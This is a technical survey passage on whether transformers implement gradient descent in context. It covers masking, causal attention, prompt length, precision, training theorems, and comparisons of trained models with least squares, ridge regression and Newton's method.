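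One can also defend the ReLU constructions by arguing that practical models could do without softmax. Bai and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers with ReLU attention performed as well as softmax models on many language tasks. These results make ReLU attention a realistic design, but they don't show that existing softmax models compute what the constructions do.

### When the query acts as an example

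Without a mask, several layers of linear attention still perform gradient descent, but the query counts as an extra example with the label 0. With enough layers and a suitable learning rate, the network fits this false example along with the real ones. On the two-example prompt, the prediction approaches $1/3$ instead of 1.

If the examples determine $w$ and least squares would predict $\hat y$, the prediction without a mask approaches

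$$\frac{\hat y}{1+x_{\text{query}}^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_{\text{query}}} .$$

With 40 standard Gaussian examples in 20 dimensions, the second term in the denominator averages about 1.05, so the network's prediction would shrink by roughly half.

In ordinary causal attention, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the examples can't attend to the query, but the query still attends to itself. This self-attention is a worse problem in a deep network, where every slot, including the query's, approaches zero. On the same prompt, the prediction falls from 0.5 after one layer to 0.25 and then 0.125.

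Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, point out that von Oswald and colleagues had not considered this problem. A single layer needs no mask if $w_0=0$, but with other starting weights the query distorts even the first step. Hagiwara's least-squares construction also needs the mask, because attention sums products over all tokens and no later layer can separate the query's contribution from that sum.

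Marker entries can replace the mask, as in the ReLU construction for general losses. In a softmax head, a marker that lowers the query's score by 10 multiplies its share of the attention by about 0.000045. Linear attention can't suppress a token this way, so the multilayer constructions for it use an explicit mask. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) also includes a sign in its mask. The examples subtract each update from their slots while the test points add it, so the network doesn't have to reverse the sign of its answer at the end.

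The constant 1 that Bai and colleagues add to every token is also a convenience, because bias terms could replace it. A marker is harder to replace because something in the prompt must show which token is the query. In text, the position or format of the examples could show this, but the network would need more layers to turn either into a marker.

### When examples cannot see later examples

Most language models use causal attention throughout. With a single layer, this doesn't change the answer, because the query comes last and can attend to all the original labels. From the second layer on, as with the sequences of vectors discussed earlier, the examples' residuals no longer all come from the same set of weights.

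If $w_j$ denotes the weights behind the residual in slot $j$, Ding and colleagues show that each layer of the usual construction computes

$$w_j\leftarrow w_j+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{j}\left(y_i-w_i^\top x_i\right)x_i .$$

Later tokens inherit the errors that earlier ones made with less data, so this isn't full-batch gradient descent, which uses all examples in every step. As layers are added, all residuals go to zero and the weights approach

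$$w_j=w_{j-1}+\frac{y_j-w_{j-1}^\top x_j}{\lVert x_j\rVert^2}\,x_j .$$

This is online gradient descent, which goes through the examples once and changes the weights just enough to fit the newest one. Each change may spoil the fit to earlier examples. Suppose $w=(2,-1)$ and the prompt contains the input $(1,0)$ with label 2, followed by $(1,1)$ with label 1. If the weights start at zero, the first example changes them to $(2,0)$ and the second to $(1.5,-0.5)$. In the opposite order, the final weights are $(2,0.5)$. Least squares finds $(2,-1)$ in either order.

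Adding layers can't fix this, since the formula already describes infinitely many. More examples may help, depending on the noise. Ding and colleagues tested noise-free regression with 16 inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each example then removes on average one sixteenth of the remaining squared error in the weights, so the expected error on the query is 0.40 after 40 examples and falls below 0.01 after about 98. In their experiment, the measured error stayed above 0.1 with 40 examples and took more than 100 to fall below 0.01. Convergence was slower when the inputs had a nonzero mean.

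With noisy labels, the error doesn't vanish, because the weights completely fit the noise in the newest example. For standard Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions, the extra error approaches 1.11 times the noise variance, whereas for least squares it goes to zero. Online gradient descent would need steps that shrink over time to average out the noise. Ding and colleagues also tried dividing the sum at token $j$ by $j$ instead of $n$, but this converged even more slowly.

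They then compared causal models with prefix language models, in which all prompt tokens can attend to one another. In trained 24-layer softmax transformers, the prefix version had an error of 0.0025 on linear regression and the causal version 0.016. When all layers shared their weights, as in the construction, the errors were 0.0086 for the prefix version and 0.19 for the causal one. The prefix version also did better on a nonlinear regression task and on classification. Shuffling the examples during training helped the causal models, but they generally still did worse than the prefix models.

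Ding and colleagues made the same comparison in language models by pretraining decoder versions of Google's T5 with each kind of attention. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the largest prefix model scored 39.5% with five examples and the largest causal model scored 30.5%. For the smallest models, the scores were 28.8% and 28.0%. These differences fit the theory, but they don't show that either model performs gradient descent, since access to the whole prompt could help in many other ways.

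Other comparisons are less clear. *CodeGen2* (2023), a study of models trained on code and text, found the benefit of prefix attention questionable. A prefix model scored about the same as a causal one on the HumanEval programming problems for most of its training. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025) reports mixed results for models that learn from data in the prompt. Its explanation is that attention in both directions can express more but makes training noisier, because each step uses prompts with the same number of examples, while a causal model can train on every number of examples in one pass.

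Causal attention also makes the order of the examples matter, as in the two-example case above. Shen and colleagues argue that sensitivity to order counts against gradient descent as an explanation of in-context learning in language models, because full-batch gradient descent ignores order. Their argument doesn't rule out the online algorithm, which also depends on order. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) found causal models more sensitive to order than prefix models on MMLU and on a sentiment task, which suggests that the attention pattern is at least part of the cause.

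This doesn't prove that causal transformers can't compute least squares. The construction that fails stores residuals in the examples' slots, whereas the Richardson construction for dynamical systems works with causal attention because it leaves the examples unchanged.

Sander and Peyré (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, instead accept an online algorithm and show when it succeeds. They construct causal transformers for noise-free sequences in which each vector is a fixed function of the previous one. The prediction error goes to zero as depth and sequence length grow if the function is a rotation or reflection, or if the sequence repeats. With linear or exponential attention, a transformer with as many layers as there are vectors already gives the limiting prediction. The softmax version also works, but it needs a start token and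 position entries to handle the normalization.

### Prompts of a different length

The original one-step construction has $\eta/n$ in its weights, so strictly speaking it is a different transformer for each number of examples. If it is built for 40 examples but given 80, the sum has twice as many terms and the learning rate effectively doubles. A single layer that was accurate before then predicts values about twice as large as they should be. Several layers can diverge; with $\eta=1$, for instance, the error in a direction where the inputs have variance 1.2 grows by 40% per layer.

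Shen et al. object that nothing explains how a language model would arrive at this factor, which becomes infinite when there are no examples. Softmax resolves much of this objection because it divides by the number of tokens automatically. He et al. tested this with models trained on 40 examples. When they supplied up to 100 examples, the error of the softmax models kept falling, while that of linear attention began to rise beyond 40.

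Automatic division doesn't make the best learning rate independent of $n$, however. For standard Gaussian inputs and noise-free labels, the result of Ahn and colleagues for one layer gives a best rate of

$$\eta=\frac{n}{n+d+1},$$

after division by $n$. With 20 dimensions, this is 0.49 for 20 examples, 0.66 for 40, and 0.98 for 1,000. Short prompts call for smaller steps because their inputs represent the distribution less well, and fixed weights can only suit one length or compromise between several.

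In other constructions, the prompt length is harder to change. Hagiwara's network computes its answer from all the tokens concatenated, so its output matrix only fits prompts of one length, and the program of Akyürek and colleagues needs more layers for longer prompts. An induction head works better across different lengths, because the sharpness of its attention only has to grow with the logarithm of the sequence length.

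### Width and precision

A token with $d+1$ entries is enough for gradient descent on $d$-dimensional inputs, but a single head can compute the full dot product between inputs only if its key vectors have at least $d$ entries. If they have only $k<d$ entries, the matrix $G=W_K^\top W_Q$ has rank at most $k$, so the head can compare inputs in at most $k$ directions. Several such heads with the same values can together supply the full dot product, which leaves the algorithm unchanged. With $d=20$ and $k=8$, three heads are enough.

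Token vectors that are too short are a bigger problem. In LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, each token has a vector of 4,096 entries. If the input and the label were both full vectors of this size, the construction would need 8,192 entries per token. A language model could only use this layout with compressed inputs and labels. Language models' weight matrices are also far less sparse than the constructed ones.

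Exact arithmetic matters most where a construction depends on very small or very large numbers. The two softmax heads subtract nearly equal averages and divide by $2\gamma$, as in numerical differentiation. A smaller $\gamma$ reduces the approximation error but magnifies rounding error. If the network rounds each average to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the relative error can be about 0.4%. For averages near 1, the result could be off by about 0.03 with $\gamma=0.13$, but by about 4 with $\gamma=0.001$. The scores that He and colleagues found after training are large enough for the construction to work despite such rounding, although in theory $\gamma$ should be as small as possible.

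Division by layer normalization involves a similar compromise, because rounding errors in the large entries can swamp the tiny numbers to be divided.

Small errors needn't add up to a large one in a deep network. For gradient descent on a convex loss, the stability argument of Bai and colleagues applies to both rounding and approximation errors. If each of 12 layers puts the weights within 0.001 of where an exact step would, the final weights are within 0.012 of those from exact gradient descent.

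## Does training arrive at the constructed weights?

Von Oswald and colleagues first tested whether training produces the constructed weights in a single head of linear attention, which is simple enough that one can compare the trained and constructed weights directly.

### One trained layer

Each prompt contained 10 examples with 10-dimensional inputs. The input entries were uniform between −1 and 1, the weight vector came from a standard Gaussian, and the labels had no noise. Every training step used 2,048 new prompts. The trained model was compared with the constructed layer, whose learning rate was tuned.

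The trained layer reached the same loss as the constructed one. This match is fairly specific because one gradient step, even at the best learning rate, removes only about half of the expected squared error. The two layers' predictions also agreed. For each prompt, both layers in effect compute a weight vector and apply it to the query, and these vectors pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity close to 1).

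Von Oswald and colleagues compared the weights themselves using the products $G$ and $U$. They divided $G$ by the average of its diagonal entries and multiplied $U$ by the same number, which removes the ambiguity in their scale. The trained and constructed matrices then looked the same. A layer that used the average of the two sets of matrices also had the same loss as a layer that used either set. Averaging usually fails when two networks compute the same function in different ways. For example, reversing the signs of both $G$ and $U$ leaves the output unchanged, but averaging the reversed matrices with the originals gives zero.

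The trained layer even failed in the same way as gradient descent. When inputs are twice as large as in training, the tuned learning rate overshoots so far that the expected error is about five times that of always answering 0. The trained layer's error rose along the same curve. Least squares would have been unaffected, so the layer was not computing that. However, the architecture rules out least squares and many other alternatives before training starts, because the output of a single layer of linear attention is always a polynomial of degree three in the entries of the prompt.

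Von Oswald and colleagues also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had learned to make only one update. The trained and constructed layers both soon diverged, because the best learning rate for one step is too large for many. When the researchers multiplied each update by 0.75, the loss of both layers fell steadily and almost identically over 50 steps.

From some random starting weights, the loss barely moved for a long time and then suddenly dropped to that of gradient descent. Adding a second attention head removed these delays. The layer did not learn gradient descent when trained on a fixed set of 128 prompts, but it matched gradient descent almost perfectly when trained on 8,192.

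### Deeper networks learn something better

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a two-layer model whose layers shared weights. It had a lower loss than two steps of plain gradient descent but matched GD++, which also transforms the inputs. GD++ had only two numbers to tune, the learning rate $\eta$ and the strength $\gamma$ of the transformation. Averaging the trained weights with constructed ones again left the loss unchanged. In a similar model with three layers, the input block of $U$ had the equal diagonal entries that GD++ requires.

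In a five-layer model with separate weights for each layer, GD++ needed its own $\eta$ and $\gamma$ at every step, or ten numbers. Its predictions then matched the model's almost perfectly on the training distribution, but less well far outside it. Averaging the weights, however, now increased the loss for most random starts, perhaps because the simple correction ignores how the layers' scales depend on one another. The evidence for five layers therefore comes from the predictions, not the weights. GD++ with ten tuned numbers is also a more flexible comparison than plain gradient descent with one.

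In the experiments with more than two layers, all token values had to be clipped to between −10 and 10 to keep training stable. The clipping also limits how large the errors can become on unusual inputs, so similar errors on those inputs are weaker evidence than in the one-layer case.

The match was worse with softmax attention. A single softmax head could not reach the loss of one gradient step, and its weight vectors pointed in noticeably different directions. Adding a second head closed most of the gap, and the two heads formed the same opposite pair that He and colleagues later found. Layer normalization also increased the loss and weakened the agreement, although it made the model more accurate than gradient descent on very large inputs.

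### The best possible single layer

Ahn and colleagues explain the one-layer result by calculating which weights minimize the expected loss. They assume Gaussian inputs with covariance $\Sigma$, a standard Gaussian weight vector, labels without noise, and a mask that removes the query from the keys and values. Their Theorem 1 states that one step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero is optimal, with the preconditioner

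$$A=\left(\frac{n+1}{n}\,\Sigma+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n}\,I\right)^{-1},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the input variances.

If one takes the form of the layer for granted, the formula follows quickly. Let $\hat\Sigma=\frac1nX^\top X$ be the covariance of the inputs in the prompt. One step from zero turns the true weights $w$ into the estimate $A\hat\Sigma w$. Setting the derivative of the expected squared error to zero gives

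$$A\,\mathbb E[\hat\Sigma^2]=\mathbb E[\hat\Sigma],$$

and for Gaussian inputs

$$\mathbb E[\hat\Sigma]=\Sigma,\qquad \mathbb E[\hat\Sigma^2]=\frac{n+1}{n}\Sigma^2+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n}\Sigma .$$

The harder part of the theorem is to show that no other choice of entries in $G$ and $U$ does better.

In a very long prompt, $A$ is $\Sigma^{-1}$, which makes learning equally fast in every direction. The terms with $1/n$ appear because the inputs in a short prompt don't reflect $\Sigma$ exactly. The trace term adds the same amount in every direction, much like the penalty in ridge regression. It has the largest effect where the inputs vary least, because noise from the other directions would otherwise be much larger than the signal there.

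The table shows the factor by which $A$ multiplies the gradient in each direction. The factors come from applying the formula to the five-dimensional test problem described earlier, in which three directions have variance 1.

| Examples in the prompt | Variance 1 | Variance 0.25 | Variance 0.0625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.82 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| Limit | 1 | 4 | 16 |

With 20 examples, the best layer takes a much smaller step in the direction with the smallest variance than $\Sigma^{-1}$ would, and on average it recovers only 27% of the true weight there. Training can therefore lower the loss by departing from textbook preconditioning when prompts are short.

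A similar theorem holds for ReLU attention, but only when the inputs are standard Gaussian and some entries of $G$ are fixed at zero. The best scores are again a multiple of $x_j^\top x_i$.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) also identifies the best single layer of linear attention. According to Ahn and colleagues, it assumes a different data distribution. Huang, Wang and Lee adapt its proof strategy in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025). They replace the true answer in the loss with the answer from one gradient step and show that this changes the loss only by a constant, so every layer that minimizes the loss must give the same output as the gradient step.

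### Does training reach the optimum?

Training could stop at weights other than the best ones, because the loss is not convex. The output depends on products of entries of $G$ and $U$, so when both matrices are zero, a small change to either one alone has no effect and the gradient is zero. Training from very small weights starts near this point, which may explain the long delays that von Oswald and colleagues observed.

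Zhang, Frei and Bartlett addressed this problem in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, also from 2023. Ahn and colleagues report that the paper proves that training a single layer by gradient descent reaches the global optimum, and that this optimum has the same structure as in Theorem 1. Huang and colleagues add that the proof concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starting from random weights with a particular symmetry. Both experiments and theory therefore support the task-training claim for one layer of linear attention on random regression problems.

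Ahn and colleagues prove weaker results for more layers. They fix most entries of the weight matrices in advance, so that each layer can only take a gradient step preconditioned by some matrix $A_\ell$. For two layers, standard Gaussian inputs and symmetric matrices, they prove that some pair of diagonal matrices is globally optimal, which amounts to gradient descent with a separate learning rate for each coordinate.

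For any number of layers, Ahn and colleagues consider preconditioners of the form $A_\ell=a_\ell\Sigma^{-1}$, where $a_\ell$ is a number. They prove that preconditioners of this form can make the gradient of the loss as small as one likes. A point with zero gradient is a critical point, which may be a minimum or a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the gradient reaches exactly zero, and they also show that the loss can have several critical points. A similar theorem also lets each layer transform the inputs, and it leads to a preconditioned form of GD++.

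Both theorems assume that the true weights have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, so a change of coordinates turns the task into regression with standard Gaussian inputs and weights. All directions are alike in that task, which makes $\Sigma^{-1}$ a natural preconditioner. If the original weights are instead standard Gaussian, as in Theorem 1, the best preconditioner for one layer is not a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$ unless the inputs have the same variance in all directions.

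In experiments with three layers, training brought the loss close to zero and each $A_\ell$ close to a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$. When the layers could transform the inputs, the learned steps were small in the early layers and larger in the later ones, which is expected if each transformation makes the problem easier for the next layer. The critical points therefore seem to be good solutions. But these models had the same entries fixed as in the theorems, so the experiments don't show whether unrestricted training would reach them.

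### Writing out the intermediate steps

Training can also teach a single layer to take many steps if the layer writes down its intermediate results, a technique known as chain of thought. Huang and colleagues ask for the weight vector itself instead of a label. The last token holds the current estimate $w$, and the layer computes

$$w\leftarrow w+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\left(x_j^\top w-y_j\right)(-\eta x_j).$$

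The attention score is now the error on an example, and the value is a multiple of that example's input. The model adds the new $w$ to the prompt as another token and repeats the computation.

Without intermediate steps, the best layer takes one gradient step and leaves a fraction $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of the expected squared error in the weights, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of examples. With 10 dimensions and 20 examples, that is about 35%. With intermediate steps, the error can fall almost to zero if $n$ is somewhat larger than $d$, and the number of steps needed grows only with $\log d$.

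Huang and colleagues prove that gradient flow finds weights that carry out gradient descent. During training, however, the model is given the estimates that gradient descent would have produced so far and must predict the next one. Only the last target is the true weight vector. The theorem therefore shows that a layer can learn gradient descent from examples of its steps, which is weaker than showing that training on answers alone leads to gradient descent.

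The layer learns more than the trajectories it was trained on. It still works when the inputs have a different covariance, as long as the eigenvalues are not too close to 0 or to $2/\eta$, above which gradient descent itself diverges. It can also continue for more steps than it was trained on. In an experiment with 10 dimensions and 20 examples, all weights started at random values and converged to the constructed pattern, up to a scale factor.

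Another way to repeat a layer is to loop it and train only on the final prediction. Gatmiry and colleagues proved in 2024 that such training can lead to several steps of gradient descent, but Huang and colleagues point out that the proven error bound was larger than that of a single step. In 20 dimensions with two loops, and ignoring constants, the bound falls below 1 only with more than three billion examples, compared with 400 for a single step. Huang and colleagues derive a bound for looped models that improves on a single step, assuming that inputs are standard Gaussian and that only the matrix that determines the scores is trained.

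### Perfect answers from a different algorithm

A model that receives feedback only on its final answer can reach zero loss without running gradient descent. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, prove this for a layer like that of Huang and colleagues, using infinitely long prompts. All input directions have the same variance $v$, which takes one of two values in training. If $w_*$ is the true weight vector, the solutions that training can reach repeat the step

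$$w\leftarrow w+\eta v\,(w_*-c\,w)$$

with learned numbers $\eta$ and $c$. Gradient descent requires $c=1$.

Suppose that the training variances are 1 and 3 and that the model takes two steps from zero. The optimal values are then $\eta=\frac23$ and $c=\frac34$:

| Input variance | Estimate after step 1 | Estimate after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | $0.67\,w_*$ | $w_*$ |
| 3 (training) | $2\,w_*$ | $w_*$ |
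| 2 (new) | $1.33\,w_*$ | $1.33\,w_*$ |

The learned estimate is exact for both training variances, which two gradient steps with a fixed learning rate can't achieve. With $\eta=\frac12$, for example, two steps reach only $0.75\,w_*$ in both cases. For a variance of 2, however, the learned estimate is a third too large. The model's extra freedom improves its fit to the training prompts but makes it less accurate on others.

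More steps make the solution more like gradient descent. With four steps, $c$ rises to 0.94 and the estimate for a variance of 2 is 6.7% too large. With eight steps, $c$ is 0.996 and the estimate is 0.4% too large. Xue and colleagues prove this trend for any even number of steps, assuming that the two trained matrices are diagonal in the same coordinates. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence for a particular algorithm when the model has few steps, but tests on new kinds of input can distinguish between algorithms.

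### Learning something other than the teacher's algorithm

Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, use gradient descent as a teacher only at the start. In a second stage, the model continues from its own estimates, and every step has the true weight vector as its target. It then learns to approximate the heavy-ball method, which adds part of the previous change to each new step:

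$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha_t\nabla L(w_t)+\beta_t(w_t-w_{t-1}).$$

Attention can compute the extra term because the earlier estimates are still in the prompt, with position codes marking the most recent ones. In a large problem with ten times as many examples as dimensions, for example, gradient descent at the best fixed learning rate eventually reduces the squared error to about 33% of its previous value at each step, compared with about 10% for the heavy-ball method.

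After $t$ steps, either method has multiplied $w_*$ by a polynomial of degree at most $t$ in $\hat\Sigma$. Cai and Cao prove that the heavy-ball method with the best coefficients gives the polynomial with the smallest expected error. Training on the true weights pushes the model to reduce the same error, which helps explain why it comes close to heavy-ball. The trained model stays about one step behind because it uses the same factor for the gradient at every step, which constrains its highest-degree term.

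The theorem guarantees that the model comes within 10% of the heavy-ball method, relative to that method's own error, only when $d$ is of order $10^{12}$, ignoring constants. But in experiments with 12 or 16 dimensions, twice as many examples as dimensions, 24 steps and random starting weights, the model closely matched the heavy-ball method. Without the second stage or the position codes, it performed about as well as gradient descent. Without the first stage, training broke down because the gradients became infinite or undefined. The algorithm a model learns thus depends on its training sequence as well as on what its architecture can express.

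For classification, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, study softmax attention. The labels are $1$ or $-1$, and each token holds $z_i=y_ix_i$. In place of the usual logistic loss, they use the exponential loss

$$L(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-w^\top z_i}.$$

With scores $-w^\top z_i$ and values $z_i$, one softmax head outputs

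$$\frac{\sum_i e^{-w^\top z_i}z_i}{\sum_l e^{-w^\top z_l}}=-\frac{\nabla L(w)}{L(w)} .$$

This is an exact step of normalized gradient descent, which here means dividing the gradient by the loss. Bai and colleagues' construction needed many heads to approximate a step for logistic regression. The single head is enough here because the loss contains the same exponentials as softmax.

Zhang and Cao trained this layer to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent, starting with all weights at zero. They prove that it learns the normalized version instead. If the imitated step has learning rate $\alpha$ and the inputs have variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the layer's learning rate approaches $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$, apart from an error that shrinks as $d$ grows.

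They take this as a sign that transformers may find algorithms other than the ones they learn from, but there is a simpler explanation. Softmax always divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the layer can't copy the teacher exactly. During training, every estimate $w$ is a random vector of length 1, so with many examples the loss is close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ for nearly every prompt. Dividing by the loss and multiplying by its typical value therefore gives almost the same step as the teacher.

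The difference between ordinary and normalized gradient descent matters once the layer runs in a loop. As the loss falls, ordinary gradient steps become tiny, while normalized steps remain large. Both methods approach the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. Ignoring constants, the error bound for ordinary gradient descent falls only from 0.33 after 100 steps to 0.24 after 10,000, while the bound for normalized gradient descent falls by a factor of 100 over the same range. In experiments with Gaussian, Laplace and uniform inputs, the looped layer closely followed normalized gradient descent. A 20-layer looped model trained end to end on the true direction also learned the constructed pattern, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

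### How much the theorems assume

The theorems simplify training in different ways. Apart from the result by Zhang and Cao, all of those in the table use linear attention.

| Theorem | What training can change | Starting weights | Data | Training target | What the theorem establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues, one layer | all weights | not considered | Gaussian inputs | query's label | global optimum |
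| Ahn and colleagues, several layers | one or two blocks per layer | not considered | Gaussian inputs, true weights with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ | query's label | gradient can become arbitrarily small |
| Huang and colleagues | all but one entry | two suitable blocks, otherwise zero | standard Gaussian inputs | each gradient-descent step, then true weights | training converges |
| Xue and colleagues | two blocks | not considered | infinitely many examples, two variances | true weights after the last step | global optimum |
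| Cai and Cao | all but one block | mostly zero | standard Gaussian inputs, $d/n\le0.1$ | gradient-descent steps, then true weights at each step | training converges |
| Zhang and Cao | all weights | zero | Gaussian inputs, $n$ at least of order $d^2$ | one gradient-descent step | training converges |

What a theorem shows about training depends partly on the starting weights. In the theorem of Huang and colleagues, the two blocks that the construction needs are nonzero from the start and the symmetry of the data keeps the others at zero, so training only has to bring those two blocks to the right values. Zhang and Cao prove more in this respect, because their blocks start at zero and become nonzero during training, although the prompt already reserves a place for the weight vector.

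None of the convergence theorems in the table covers a network whose layers have separate weights. For such networks, the evidence that unrestricted training leads to GD++ comes from experiments like the five-layer one, where the network's predictions matched those of GD++ but the simple comparison of weights failed.

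## Do trained regression models behave like the constructed algorithms?

The closest matches between trained and constructed weights come from small models with linear attention. Standard transformers also have softmax attention, a causal mask, feed-forward networks and layer normalization, so they have no obvious blocks to compare with a construction. Researchers have instead compared these models' predictions with those of textbook algorithms. On prompts like those in training, the predictions are close to least squares or ridge regression, and they improve from layer to layer about as fast as Newton's method. The match is much worse at high numerical precision and on prompts unlike those in training.

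### Agreement with least squares and ridge regression

Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on prompts of 40 examples, with Gaussian inputs and weight vectors. The model with the lowest validation loss had 16 layers, 4 heads per layer and token vectors of length 512. They compared it with textbook algorithms on eight-dimensional problems, using two measures:

- *Squared prediction difference* is the average squared difference between two methods' predictions, over many prompts and queries.
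- *Implicit linear weight difference* compares the weight vectors behind the predictions. A transformer doesn't output a weight vector, so they kept the examples fixed, collected the model's answers to many queries and fitted a weight vector to those answers. The measure is the average squared distance between two such vectors.

Without label noise, the model agreed closely with least squares for almost any number of examples. Both measures of the difference between them, divided by the dimension, stayed below 0.01. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those of the shortest one. Nearest-neighbor averaging, a single gradient step, one pass of online gradient descent and ridge regression with a fixed penalty all matched the model less closely.

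They then added noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels and drew the entries of $w$ with variance $\tau^2$. For every combination of $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$ they tried, the model's predictions most closely matched ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, which gives the best possible prediction. Ridge regression with this penalty approaches least squares as the noise goes to zero.

The best-matching algorithm also changed with depth. In tests without noise, one-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more layers matched least squares. The ridge-like models may not be adding a penalty, because stopping gradient descent early also pulls the estimate toward zero, most strongly in the directions where the inputs vary least. The deeper models could still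 be running gradient descent, since many steps would also lead to the least-squares answer, and the comparison included only one gradient step and one online pass.

### Why matching predictions don't identify an algorithm

Two procedures can agree on every training prompt and still be different algorithms. Suppose that all training inputs are one-dimensional and equal to 1 or −1. Least squares and a single gradient step from zero with $\eta=1$ give the weights

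$$\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{n}.$$

Since every $x_i^2$ is 1, the two denominators are equal, and the procedures agree on every such prompt whatever the labels are. They disagree as soon as the inputs have a different size:

| Examples | Least squares | One gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (−1, −1.6) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| (2, 4) and (−2, −3.2) | 1.8 | 7.2 |
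| (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −0.8) | 1.8 | 0.45 |

A model trained on inputs of 1 and −1 has the same loss whichever procedure it implements, and more tests on such inputs would not distinguish the procedures.

Gaussian inputs leave a similar ambiguity. Least squares multiplies $\frac1nX^\top y$ by $1/\lambda$ along each eigenvector of $\hat\Sigma=\frac1nX^\top X$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Ridge regression, gradient descent from zero and the Newton iteration replace $1/\lambda$ with some other function $p(\lambda)$. With 40 standard Gaussian examples in 20 dimensions, the eigenvalues lie roughly between 0.09 and 2.9, so any method whose $p(\lambda)$ is close to $1/\lambda$ in that range will make similar predictions to least squares.

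For example, about 130 gradient steps with $\eta=0.6$ leave at most 0.1% of the error in any direction. But doubling the inputs quadruples the eigenvalues, making the largest nearly 12. Each step then multiplies the error in the steepest direction by about −6, so the method diverges, while least squares still gives the right answer.

### Intermediate results

Akyürek and colleagues used probes to look for two intermediate results in the activations of models trained on four-dimensional problems. These were $X^\top y$, which both of their constructions build up from the examples, and the least-squares weight vector. The probes could predict $X^\top y$ from about layer 7 and the weight vector from about layer 12. This order is expected, since $X^\top y$ is used to compute the weights.

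A small neural network probe recovered $X^\top y$ and the weight vector better than a linear probe did, so the model doesn't store them as plainly as the constructions do. As a control, the researchers trained a transformer with the same weight vector in every prompt, which left nothing to learn from the examples. Probes recovered $X^\top y$ much less well from that model. Finding the weight vector in a late layer is weak evidence for any particular algorithm, because every accurate method must arrive at something equivalent to it. Finding $X^\top y$ in an earlier layer is more specific evidence, although many regression algorithms use it.

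Fu and colleagues compared whole sequences of intermediate predictions. They trained a 12-layer transformer with the same setup as Garg and colleagues, froze it, and fitted a new readout to each layer to get that layer's predictions. They then matched each layer to the number of Newton iterations, or of gradient steps, whose errors were most similar to its own. Their main measure was the cosine similarity between the two lists of errors along a prompt, and comparing implied weight vectors gave the same trends.

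The predictions improved with depth. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three further Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers essentially computed least squares. All of these methods converge to the same answer, so the evidence comes from how quickly the layers approach it rather than from similarity alone.

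The earlier comparison on inputs with very uneven variances gave the same result. Each prompt there had its own randomly rotated covariance matrix, so a preconditioner stored in the weights could not have explained the transformer's speed. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, didn't improve from layer to layer when trained in the same way, so the task and the refitted readouts don't explain the speed either. The LSTM fitted recent examples better than early ones, much as online gradient descent does.

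These results are strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but they don't single out the Newton iteration, because BFGS, a method that gradually builds an estimate of the curvature, showed the same linear trend. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that transformers approximate "some second-order method". In a footnote, they count GD++, the fast variant of gradient descent studied by Vladymyrov and colleagues, as further support.

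The trained model also can't be running the paper's own construction, which computes one Newton iteration per layer. Three iterations raise the highest power of $X^\top X$ about eightfold, while a layer of linear attention can only triple it. If each trained layer really makes as much progress as three iterations, the layers must either use their nonlinear parts or reach the same accuracy with a formula that needs only lower powers. Part of the apparent speed may come from comparing the model with the textbook iteration, which starts from a poor estimate. At a condition number of 34, which is typical of 40 Gaussian examples in 20 dimensions, starting from a well-chosen multiple of the identity matrix would save about six iterations. A model trained on many inputs of the same kind can store such a starting point in its weights.

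### Numerical precision

Progress slowed in the last layers of Fu and colleagues' model. They suggest that the error was already so small that training did little to make these layers precise. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) examined this limit in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, using two standards from numerical analysis. An algorithm should reach the precision of the computer's arithmetic if it runs long enough, and it should work on all problems of its type. In the 32-bit arithmetic they used, the first standard means a squared error of about $10^{-14}$.

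In one experiment, researchers trained softmax transformers with up to 64 layers on noise-free problems with 20 examples in five dimensions. As depth increased, the error at first fell faster than that of gradient descent, consistent with the results of Fu and colleagues. But the gains soon shrank, and the models with 32 and 64 layers performed similarly. The best squared error was about $10^{-8}$, roughly a million times larger than gradient descent's. If every additional layer performed another iteration of a convergent algorithm, the error should have kept falling.

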